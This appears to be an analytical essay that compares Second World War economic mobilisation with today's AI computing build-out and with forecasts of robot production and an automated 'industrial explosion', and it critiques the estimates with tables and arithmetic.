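Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a result of 0.30 means 30 percentage points. "Overseas" is 1 for countries an ocean away from the fighting, "command" is 1 for the Soviet Union in the Second World War, and "second war" is 1 for all the cases from that war. Otherwise each is 0. Doubling income per head adds 19 points to the predicted rise. For Britain in 1940 the equation predicts a rise of 30 points, and the burden rose by 29. For Japan in 1942 it predicts 4, and the actual rise was 6. The prediction is less accurate for Germany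 in 1940, at 25 points when the burden rose by 17.

The equation accounts for 82% of the variation, but the command term applies only to the Soviet Union, so it fits the Soviet figure perfectly whatever caused the surge. Without the term, the equation predicts a Soviet rise of 1 point, when the actual rise was 33. If Harrison re-estimates the equation without the term, it explains only 43% of the variation, and the effect of income is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The result therefore depends on assuming that the Soviet Union was a special case.

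His test of total output has too few cases, only 20, to separate the effect of income from that of distance. Income per head and whether the case comes from the second war together explain about three-fifths of the differences in wartime GDP growth, but the effect of income disappears when he also allows for distance. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were both rich and beyond the reach of most enemy bombers and armies. The evidence on food is more convincing than these equations because it shows how poverty interfered with mobilisation.

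### The Soviet exception and the role of planning

Relative to its population, the Soviet Union put about as many people in uniform as one would expect from its income, but it equipped its ground and air forces as heavily as countries with two or three times its income per head. Harrison attributes this above all to the collective farms, which prevented peasants from withholding food.

Historians once gave more credit to central planning and to closeness to the front. This seemed obvious from a comparison of the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, where countries with more planning and a nearer enemy mobilised more. In 1988 Harrison himself argued that Germany had suffered from the lack of a single authority over resources.

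Ten years later he rejected both explanations after considering more countries. Japan had highly centralised controls but mobilised late. Germany reached a high burden early despite constant rivalry between its officials. The Soviet Union made its largest shift in 1941 and 1942, when its administration was in chaos, and orderly planning returned only after the surge. American munitions output also grew fastest in 1942, before the metal-rationing plan took effect. Distance from the fighting doesn't explain the differences either, since Italy's burden stagnated even as the fighting reached its territory.

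Harrison argues that success depended instead on keeping an economy integrated under intense stress, so that food still reached the towns and coal still reached the steelworks. This explanation fits the cases, but it is nearly circular, because the main evidence that an economy could hold together is that it did. It also doesn't exclude planning, since he lists central planning and rationing among the things that held the Soviet economy together, along with coercion, leadership, patriotism and control of food. The evidence shows that a surge didn't require detailed plans, but it doesn't show that a poor country could have managed one without a state able to seize the harvest.

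In a 2019 lecture, Harrison identified two good starting points for waging war in the twentieth century: a wealthy market economy, or totalitarian control combined with indifference to the harm to the population. He limits the argument to 1914–1945. In earlier centuries most people had to work on the land, and governments could not count and tax output well enough to take half of it. After 1945, he suggests, nuclear weapons let fairly small or poor countries acquire enormous destructive power cheaply, so economic strength may matter less to who wins. That is a reason to be cautious about predicting victory from GDP, but it has little bearing on how fast a rich country could expand an industry.

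## The AI build-out measured against the wartime surges

AI is the nearest thing to a prioritised sector in today's American economy. Private investors fund it ahead of other sectors, and the supply of AI chips has been growing almost as fast as American munitions output did between 1940 and 1943. But AI investment is only about 2% of American GDP.

### How much computing the United States uses

Official statistics count AI under cloud computing, software and other industries. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, instead estimate the size of the AI economy from electricity use. A chip of a given type draws a known amount of power, so the electricity that AI data centres use indicates how many hours their chips run. Korinek and McKelvey multiply each chip type's hours by its hourly rental price. The total is the rental value of all AI computing in the United States,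 including computing that companies do on their own chips.

The table counts physical computing in H100 equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a standard unit.

| United States | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Average annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing (billion dollars) | 37 | 90 | 219 | 2.4x |
| Physical computing (million H100 equivalents) | 1.1 | 3.4 | 10.7 | 3.1x |
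| Cost of the electricity (billion dollars) | 2.3 | 5.9 | 11.9 | 2.3x |

Computing grew faster than spending because newer chips do more work per dollar, about 1.3 times as much each year. Korinek and McKelvey hold the rental price of each chip type constant, so this gain comes only from the move to newer chips. If rents on older chips changed, the true gain was larger or smaller. A second estimate, based on worldwide chip sales, roughly agrees with the first once Korinek and McKelvey allow for its wider coverage. Worldwide spending grew 3.9x in 2024 and 2.7x in 2025, faster than American spending.

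### Why output appears to grow by more than 2,000% a year

Korinek and McKelvey also estimate that quality-adjusted AI output grew by 2,290% in 2024 and 2,271% in 2025, or nearly 24-fold each year. No wartime industry grew nearly that fast. The estimate includes better algorithms as well as growth in chips and data centres. Their policy brief, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), ranks algorithms as the largest of the three causes.

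They assume that half of all AI computing goes into developing models and half into inference, which means running them for users. For inference, they track the lowest price of a given level of benchmark performance on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The price per token, a fragment of a word, fell by 97% a year. Models also gave longer answers each year, so the price of a comparable answer fell by 94%, or about sixteenfold. Spending rose 2.4-fold and each dollar bought about 16 times as much, so inference output rose about 39-fold.

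For model development, the calculation uses an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of fixed performance falls by about two-thirds a year. Combined with the growth in physical computing, this gives about 8.8-fold growth. The average of 39 and 8.8, weighting the two activities by the first year's prices, is almost 24. Using the second year's prices would give about 14, so the choice of prices alone changes the result considerably.

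The choice of deflator matters even more. Statistical agencies rarely record price falls of more than 20–30% a year, even for semiconductors. Using a 30% fall in the price of inference for 2025, instead of 94%, would reduce the estimated growth in its output from 39-fold to 3.5-fold.

A 94% fall is a reasonable estimate of how quickly a given benchmark score gets cheaper. Treating it as growth in output also requires assuming that higher scores are worth correspondingly more to users, which Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge is uncertain. A company that uses AI to sort its email may gain almost nothing from a model that solves harder mathematics problems. If all the improvement had passed into final goods and services, American GDP growth would have been about 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey give these figures as an upper bound and do not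 claim that official GDP is now far wrong.

The wartime counts of planes and shells contain no such adjustment. A comparable figure for bombers would multiply their number by the improvement in how often they hit their targets. Physical computing is therefore much fairer to compare with wartime production.

The price data show that AI's share of the economy has not yet shrunk as prices have fallen, although the Baumol effect would predict that it should. Spending more than doubled each year while prices collapsed. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens still appears to be growing much faster than supply. But some of this demand comes from AI companies that are spending investors' money on future models. The AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023,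 according to *Data Insights*, a series by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Investors could withdraw such money much faster than a wartime government would cancel its weapons orders.

### Worldwide chip sales and company spending

The closest equivalent to weapons deliveries is the supply of new AI chips. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. American munitions output grew by an average of 2.9x a year between 1940 and 1943. There are signs that growth in chip sales has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that this may be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next chip, Rubin, by July 2026.

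The total stock of AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022 on Epoch AI's figures, faster than new sales. If sales keep growing at 2.5x a year, growth in the stock must eventually slow to that rate.

As with aircraft, counting chips misses some of the growth. Broadcom, which produces Google's custom AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but *Broadcom TPU compute shipments doubled from Q2 to Q3 2026* (Somala and You, 2026) finds that their combined computing power doubled. Raw computing power can also be too narrow a measure. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Li, 2026) estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

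Company spending has grown more slowly than chip capacity. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, nearly three times their 2024 spending, or growth of about 1.7x a year. Adding SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, brings the total to as much as $828 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*.

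### How far a larger share of GDP could take AI

American GDP is about $32 trillion, so the four companies' planned spending is about 2.3% of it. However, some of the money goes abroad or to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States. If the same is true of the spending, the American part is 1.6% of GDP. But other companies also invest in AI, and the five-company total is 2.6%. Even *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), a detailed study of the national accounts, could not cleanly separate AI from the rest of information technology. A reasonable central estimate is 2%, about the share the American military took in 1940.

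If AI investment rose from 2% of GDP to 45%, the American military burden at its wartime peak, its share of the economy would grow 22.5-fold. The next table shows how long this and two smaller shifts would take at three rates of spending growth. The first is the four companies' growth over the past year, and the second is their average since 2024. The third is the growth that would bring their spending to $1 trillion in 2027, a level Fitzgerald thinks likely. The table assumes that GDP at current prices grows by 6% a year, close to the 6.2% annual rate for the third quarter in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

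| AI investment as a share of GDP | Multiple of today's share | Years at 1.84x a year | Years at 1.7x a year | Years at 1.37x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 5 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| 45% | 22.5 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 12.1 |

The American military burden rose from 2% to 43% in three years. At the two faster rates in the table, AI investment would reach only about 8–10% of GDP in three years. If AI investment started from 1.6% or 2.6% of GDP instead of 2%, the largest multiple would change to 28 or 17, but the date would move by only about half a year at 1.7x a year.

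The 45% row is an upper limit on what a share shift could do, not a forecast. Americans accepted such a burden for a short time during a world war, and private companies have no power to impose one. Keeping the share high would also be expensive, because much of the equipment has a short life. About 65% of Google's recent spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years.

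The ceiling applies to spending, and computing capacity can grow faster than spending. If each dollar continued to buy 1.3 times as much computing every year, it would buy 5.5 times as much after 6.5 years. Together with the 22.5-fold share shift, this would raise the computing capacity that companies add each year about 124-fold, before counting any growth in GDP. But chips may not keep improving at this rate, and a rush of orders can raise their prices. Korinek and McKelvey note that computing had already become more expensive by 2026.

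### Labour and money

In 1939, 17% of the United States labour force was unemployed or on work relief. The country has no comparable reserve of labour today. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, but consumer prices in October were 3.8% higher than a year earlier (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The build-out also seems to be displacing other investment. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4%, while housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3% because data centres squeezed out home building. High borrowing costs probably hurt home building too.

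A government could speed up this diversion by restricting other construction, as the American government did in 1942. It could not create idle workers, so other industries and consumers would be hurt much sooner than they were in 1940.

Money is the obstacle that government priority could remove most directly. The four large companies' free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026 from $209 billion a year earlier. It was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the latest quarter. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that investment by the four companies and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

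The companies can keep increasing investment, but they will need more money from sources other than their operations. Suppose investment starts equal to cash from operations and grows 1.7x a year, while that cash grows 1.4x a year, roughly the growth Amazon expects in its cloud revenue. After three years, 44% of the companies' investment would have to come from lenders, shareholders or past savings. Investors are already nervous. On 30 October 2026 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of AI spending, though a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel also contributed.

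During the war, the government took over this risk by paying for almost 90% of the aircraft industry's expansion. It could do the same for data centres and chip plants with loans, guarantees or public ownership. Government support would help less with orders, which are already plentiful. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, so its suppliers have the kind of assurance that American missile makers say they lack.

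### Chips, power and places to build

More money would not immediately produce more chips. Ford and General Motors converted their factories to war work, but car factories could not be converted to make chips because they have no clean rooms or lithography machines. New chip plants take years to build. The Taiwanese company TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. By contrast, Standard Oil had a synthetic rubber plant running eight months after the government chose the process.

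According to Epoch AI, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor very quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. The supply of processors themselves was not the limit. As in the war, relieving one shortage could expose another.

Chipmakers can convert some of their existing capacity to AI. Memory makers have already moved capacity from ordinary computer memory to the kind that AI chips use, and plants that make advanced phone processors can also make AI processors. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the American government require companies to fill its orders before others, so it could direct existing American capacity towards AI at the expense of phones, cars and other products. But priority achieves little once most orders have it, as happened with the wartime ratings. A government that wanted faster growth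 would also have to ration the scarce parts or pay for new plants years ahead.

Electricity could become the tightest limit if AI took a much larger share of the economy. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much power as New York state. In Korinek and McKelvey's figures, electricity costs rose almost as fast as spending on computing. If the United States accounts for 20 gigawatts, a fivefold increase in AI's share of GDP might therefore require about 100 gigawatts, a fifth of what the country's power stations now generate on average. The 22.5-fold increase to a 45% share would require 450 gigawatts, nearly all of that output. Chips may come to use less electricity per dollar, but they would have to improve a great deal to make a 45% share possible.

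Electricity made up only about 5% of the companies' computing costs in 2025, so its price is unlikely to stop them. They could pay several times as much and outbid most other users, but they still need enough generators, transformers and power lines. In October Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

Priority could help with power and land, though more slowly than with money. A government could shorten reviews of new power lines, let AI sites buy transformers first, or build power stations itself. It could also offer federal land to companies that could not get permission elsewhere. Residents often oppose data centres because of their noise, water use and effect on electricity bills, and local authorities can refuse permission or delay it for years. Wartime officials also had to find land and power,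 but people living near a new bomber plant had a much stronger reason to accept it.

The American government has the least control over foreign suppliers. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, mainly in Taiwan. South Korean firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Washington can offer these companies money or pressure their governments, but it cannot direct their factories as it directed American ones in 1942. Imports let the United States invest more in AI than its own chip plants could supply, much as Lend-Lease helped Britain use more weapons than it made. But the United States already receives 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity. Even if it obtained every chip that now goes elsewhere, its supply would grow by a factor of only 1.4.

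## Forecasts that use the wartime record for robots and automated industry

Humanoid robots are a far smaller industry than AI computing. Denain and Rivière of Epoch AI estimate that factories made about 16,000 of them in 2025. Even at $100,000 each, they would have cost $1.6 billion, or 0.005% of American GDP. Shifting more of GDP to robots could therefore multiply the industry thousands of times before its share reached any ceiling, but factories and parts would limit growth much sooner.

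Denain and Rivière collected their figures on shells and drones to forecast how fast robot production could grow. They ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, so that manufacturers could sell almost any number of them.

### How much demand shocks sped up production

The method compares growth before and after a sudden rise in demand. The last column of the table shows the second multiplier divided by the first.

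| Case | Annual multiplier before | Annual multiplier after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighters, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0x | 4.65x | about 4.7 |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2 |
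| American and European shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0x | 1.7x | about 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière conclude that shocks multiplied the growth rate by 1.4 to 2.2 "in the most comparable cases". Synthetic rubber is far above this range and drones are below it, so the range across all six cases is 1.2 to 4.7.

One reason to leave out rubber is that an industry starting from almost nothing can show enormous percentage growth, but humanoid robots are also starting from almost nothing. The drone figure of 1.32x a year probably includes many civilian machines, since it is close to the 1.29x implied by the 33-month doubling time that Denain and Rivière give for drones of all kinds. Ukraine's own drone output grew by about 2.1x a year between 2024 and 2026.

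The ratios also depend on the years chosen. American combat aircraft output grew an average of 2.9x a year over the first two years after 1940, but 2.2x a year over the first four. Dividing these by the fighters' earlier rate of 1.25x gives ratios of 2.3 and 1.8. Soviet factories built tanks 2.5 times as fast in 1942 as in late 1941, but growth averaged only about 1.4x a year up to 1944. The "before" figure for American tanks is a problem because output was already growing 2.57x a year, which is hardly a peacetime rate. A slower starting rate would have made the ratio much larger.

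All six are also cases in which output surged. American makers of Javelin missiles faced a sudden rise in demand in 2022 too, but raised production by only 14% in two years. Including such failures would lower the range.

### What this implies for robots in 2030

Denain and Rivière imagine a shock at the end of 2027. They assume humanoid production will have reached 200,000 a year by then, and that its growth will have slowed to a doubling every nine months, or 2.5x a year. Multiplying that rate by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.5x to 5.5x a year. Three years at those rates would raise output 44- to 170-fold, to between 9 and 34 million a year, which is close to their forecast of 10–30 million.

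This is much faster than the wartime growth it is based on. American munitions output rose 25-fold between 1940 and 1943. Heavy bomber output grew 158-fold over those years, but from only 61 planes. Applying a wartime ratio to an industry that is already growing very fast assumes that a shock speeds up such an industry as much as a mature one, and the six cases provide little evidence for that.

A separate estimate, based on factories and parts, gives lower figures for humanoids and for quadrupeds, which are four-legged robots.

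| Yearly output at the end of 2030 | Output in 2025 | From past demand shocks | Clearly achievable with factories and parts | More ambitious but plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 10–30 million | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 15–60 million | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 150–600 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The second estimate seems the better guide for humanoids, because it allows for the time companies need to build factories. In China they can build one in six to nine months if they spend whatever it takes, though ten to twelve months is usual. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, while refitting an existing car plant takes six to ten months. Companies would therefore spend much of 2028 on construction, leaving about two years of full-speed growth.

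Ten million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet of factory, more than four times what American aircraft, engine and propeller plants had at the start of 1941. Denain and Rivière based this figure on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant intended to make 10,000 humanoids a year, and assumed it would reach 60% of that output. RoboFab now makes 500 a year at most. At that rate, 10 million robots a year would need 1.4 billion square feet, so the forecast relies on a twelvefold increase in output that the plant has not yet achieved.

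Production would probably be limited first by reducers, the precise gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A simple humanoid needs about six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 robots if nobody else bought any. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could grow 10- to 30-fold after a shock, since making reducers requires precision but no clean rooms. More dexterous hands could triple the number each robot needs. Other parts would run short soon afterwards, as current output of torque sensors would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids and current output of planetary roller screws for 1.5 million.

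Shipments in 2026 have so far kept up with the trend, though estimates for the first half of the year vary from 19,100 worldwide (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026) to more than 40,000 from China alone (Liao, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, or 5.3 times as many as a year earlier (Gasgoo, *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1*, 2026). Even the lowest figure exceeds the 16,000 that Denain and Rivière estimate for all of 2025.

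But most of these robots are not doing ordinary work. Entertainment, research and the collection of training data account for over 60% of shipments, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026*. This demand could run out long before it reaches millions of robots, and further growth would then require robots useful enough for factories and warehouses to order.

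### Converting car factories

A more ambitious forecast starts from the car industry's wartime switch to planes and tanks. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimates that converted car factories could make about a billion humanoid robots a year, perhaps within five years. Todd divides the total weight of cars made each year (about 90 million at 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg) by 80 kg per robot. This gives 1.7 billion robots, which Todd halves to allow for the difficulty of conversion.

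Weight is a poor measure of the parts a robot requires. A billion humanoids with six planetary reducers each would require 6 billion reducers, 2,000 times current output, and car factories have no spare reducers. A commenter on Todd's original post objected that materials and logistics, rather than the factory itself, usually limit production.

The wartime precedent is also weaker than it sounds, because car makers assembled only about a ninth of the American military planes delivered in 1944, and Ford needed a new building to make its bombers. Car makers did contribute many parts and much knowledge of mass production, which robot makers could also use.

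Todd expects a robot's cost to fall from $100,000 to $10,000 as production rises a thousandfold, assuming each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. Lafond and colleagues found that, after separating out improvements that came with time, wartime unit costs fell by about 4% per doubling of cumulative output and contract prices by 7%. At those rates, the robot would still cost $48,000 to $66,000 after ten doublings, which is about a thousandfold increase. The wartime data therefore do not support Todd's figure, though it is possible, since solar panel costs have fallen by 20% per doubling for decades.

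Todd expects the expansion to take far longer without car factories. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes 17 years if production doubles every year, and 44 years at the 30% annual growth that many large companies have sustained.

One reply to Todd proposed a faster timetable based on aircraft. It took the wartime record to show that production grew roughly tenfold in the first year or two and then doubled every year, and suggested that robot production might rise from 10,000 to a billion a year in five years. Each growth pattern in the next table starts from 10,000 robots.

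| Growth pattern | After two years | After four years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every year | 1 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Tenfold over two years, then doubling every year | 100,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| American combat aircraft from 1940 | 83,000 | 247,000 | – |
| American heavy bombers from 1940 | 429,000 | 2.7 million | – |

The reply is about right for the early surge if "a year or two" means two years. Monthly deliveries of military planes rose nearly tenfold between January 1940 and December 1941. But after 1942, annual output of combat aircraft more than doubled only once, and it then rose by only 1.4x in 1944. Reaching a billion robots would require tenfold growth in each of five years, and no wartime aircraft programme came near that. Even if robots grew as fast as output of heavy bombers, which started from almost nothing, they would reach only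 2.7 million in four years.

### Factories that build more factories

All these comparisons assume that people do the building. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could speed up the expansion two- to tenfold, partly because the first robots could help build more factories. If robots could do all the work, industry could grow in a way that no wartime economy did.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, set out this argument. The loop has four steps:

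1. AI-controlled machines run mines, power stations and factories without human workers.
2. The factories make more machines, including robots and the parts for new factories.
3. Some of these replace worn-out equipment, and some of the output goes to people.
4. The owners put the rest to work, so the larger stock of machines makes more the following year.

A simple equation describes the result:

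growth rate = s × (q − d)

Here *q* is the value each dollar of machinery produces in a year, minus the cost of materials and energy, *d* is the fraction of the machinery's value lost to wear each year, and *s* is the share of the remainder that owners reinvest. Suppose *q* is 0.85 and *d* is 0.06. If owners reinvest everything, the stock of machinery grows at a continuously compounded rate of 0.79 a year and doubles in less than eleven months. If they reinvest half, it doubles in 21 months. If they reinvest a tenth, it takes nearly nine years.

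Today's economy cannot do this because new machines need workers, and nobody can manufacture workers. In the Second World War, governments staffed weapons plants mainly by taking workers from other industries or bringing new people into the workforce, and both sources ran out. The weapons themselves could not be used to produce more weapons. An industry can grow only so far by taking a larger share of the economy, whereas a loop of this kind enlarges the whole economy.

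Davidson and Hadshar expect an earlier stage in which AI directs human labourers, and guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply gains of 2x from better workers, 3x from better-run firms and 2x from office workers moving to manual jobs. The tenfold estimate seems too high, because those workers would still need machines and materials. During the war, productivity rose sharply in American aircraft plants but fell in manufacturing as a whole.

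### Two ways to estimate the doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar make two rough estimates for robots. The first uses American manufacturing capital, which in 2022 was worth about twice the value that manufacturers added that year. At that rate, factories would need about two years to produce their own value again. Round-the-clock work and better management by AI might reduce this to a year or less.

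The second estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A robot that matched the best labourers and worked day and night might do $240,000 of work a year. Robots cost about $100,000, so one would pay for itself in five months. But that price is for robots made in existing factories. Including the cost of building new factories quickly lengthens the time to one or two years, and cheap AI labour then shortens it to about a year. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method, and call the whole piece a rough research note.

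The most detailed estimate is in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the charitable funder Coefficient Giving. Binder used input-output tables, as Harrison did to trace the miners and steelworkers behind a Soviet tank. His tables, for the United States in 2017, cover about 400 industries. He added data on the buildings and equipment each industry needs, replaced its workers with robots and computers, and calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together. The table below converts his results into doubling times. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

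| Years for output to double | Plants used as they are now | Plants run around the clock, with normal stoppages | Plants that never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

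These figures assume no new technology beyond what is needed to replace human labour. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that industries can choose methods suited to cheap labour and expensive capital, including some from as far back as 1947, which shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months. That estimate is less secure because it assumes factories can freely mix methods from different decades.

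Binder suggested the first of Davidson and Hadshar's two methods, and Davidson commented on Binder's drafts, so their work is not independent. Still, economists who have modelled the main idea widely accept it. Trammell and Korinek also find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth. The disagreement is mostly about whether full automation will happen, and Binder says his tables cannot settle that.

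### Construction time and the first few years

A loop slows down when new factories take time to build, because machines entering service today came from the smaller economy of a year or two ago. If *r* is the growth rate without delays and *L* is the delay in years, the actual rate *g* satisfies:

g = r × e^(−gL)

With *r* at 0.79, output doubles in 0.9 years without a delay, 1.4 years with a one-year delay and 1.9 years with a two-year delay. Long delays also reduce the benefit of better machines. With a two-year delay, making machines twice as productive shortens the doubling time only from 1.9 to 1.3 years.

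Binder assumes a delay of six months for structures and one month for equipment. He counts from when the average dollar is spent, so a six-month delay corresponds to about a year of building. A year is reasonable for the fastest recent factories but optimistic for chip plants and power lines. Delays alone do not bring growth in his model back to normal, though. With a two-year delay for structures, the doubling time is still 1.4 years when plants run around the clock.

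The larger delay comes at the beginning, because today's economy produces too little of what fast growth needs. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, construction, machinery, metals, metal products, vehicles and electronics make up 62% of output, compared with 10% in the United States now. Machinery alone rises from 1% to 17%. An industrial explosion would therefore start with an even larger shift in the makeup of output than the wartime ones, though the shares are not strictly comparable, because these include goods that industries sell to each other.

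*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) forecasts that the supply of electricity would take roughly four years to reach twice its present level and only two more to reach four times that level. Within a few years, factories would be making robots by the tens of millions. This is faster than the growth Denain and Rivière consider plausible, which is 5–10 million humanoids three years after a shock, but Binder counts every kind of robot and assumes the AI to control them already exists.

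### Mines, energy and chips

Poorer ores would slow growth only slightly, because mining is about 1% of output. Binder expects mines for copper and similar metals to need two to three times as much capital per ton over the first few doublings. In his model, more expensive metals lower the growth rate of 0.79 a year by about 0.02.

Energy is a stronger constraint. Creating enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal instead would severely damage the climate. Switching to nuclear power lowers Binder's growth rate from 0.79 to 0.50 a year, and solar power with four hours of batteries lowers it to 0.45. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder agreed that four hours of storage would not be enough, so the solar figure is too high. He now expects an economy without fossil fuels to double in closer to two years than one.

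Commenters also suggested that a shortage of advanced chips would limit growth across the economy. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could afford to build extra chip plants early. But he had not studied the question in detail, and a table that combines all semiconductors can hide a shortage of one kind, just as national totals for metals hid shortages in 1942.

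### The work that stays human

In wartime factories, one missing part or skill repeatedly stopped a whole line. The few jobs that only people can do might likewise hold back an automated economy. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. That is more than four doublings, which would leave time to automate the remaining tasks.

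The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that people can move to the remaining jobs. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, doubts this in Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Even if a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, he argues, somebody still has to be there for the other 1%. He also points to unwritten knowledge, such as the settings that keep a particular chip-making machine running. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, replies that companies have a strong reason to train AI on these jobs, and that more capable AI could learn them by trial and error.

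Economic history gives some support to Lee's side. Jones and Tonetti calculate that about 87% of the growth in American businesses' total factor productivity from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if they had automated no further tasks after 1950, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. Better machines help much less when people still have to do the same tasks. This is consistent with Binder, who assumes that nearly every task is automated, but it shows how much Binder's conclusion depends on that assumption.

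Lee also thinks that robots will need frequent repair, and that going from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, durable machines would take 10 to 20 years. Higher costs alone would not stop the loop, since output would still double in a year and a half if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder expects and plants ran around the clock. Repairs that only human technicians can do would be a more serious problem, because each new robot would add to the technicians' work.

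Cotra thinks that within ten years AI will more likely than not be able to keep itself running and growing without people. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance of happening within twenty years.

### Who would accept the squeeze?

According to Binder, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of what they invest only replaces worn-out capital. A country would have to reinvest far more to grow as fast as the tables allow. Binder expects prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid households for machinery and construction workers.

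Wartime governments imposed such a squeeze with taxes, rationing and bans on civilian goods. Most people accepted it because they feared defeat and expected the sacrifice to end. Binder relies instead on competition between states or countries. He thinks one of them would always let robots expand, because if one refuses, its neighbours can overtake it within a few years. That is a good reason to expect some country to try, but it doesn't show that voters in a large democracy, many of whom already object to a single data centre nearby, would accept less housing or more expensive cars for several years.

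A government that could ignore such objections might move faster. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether authoritarian states could lose the race to build advanced AI but still achieve industrial dominance. The Soviet Union out-mobilised richer countries by controlling food and punishing people who left their jobs, though its population suffered terribly.

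The cut in consumption might be short-lived. If an economy reinvested half its output and doubled every 20 months, its supply of consumer goods would also double every 20 months. But people would have to give up goods before that growth happened, based on a forecast.
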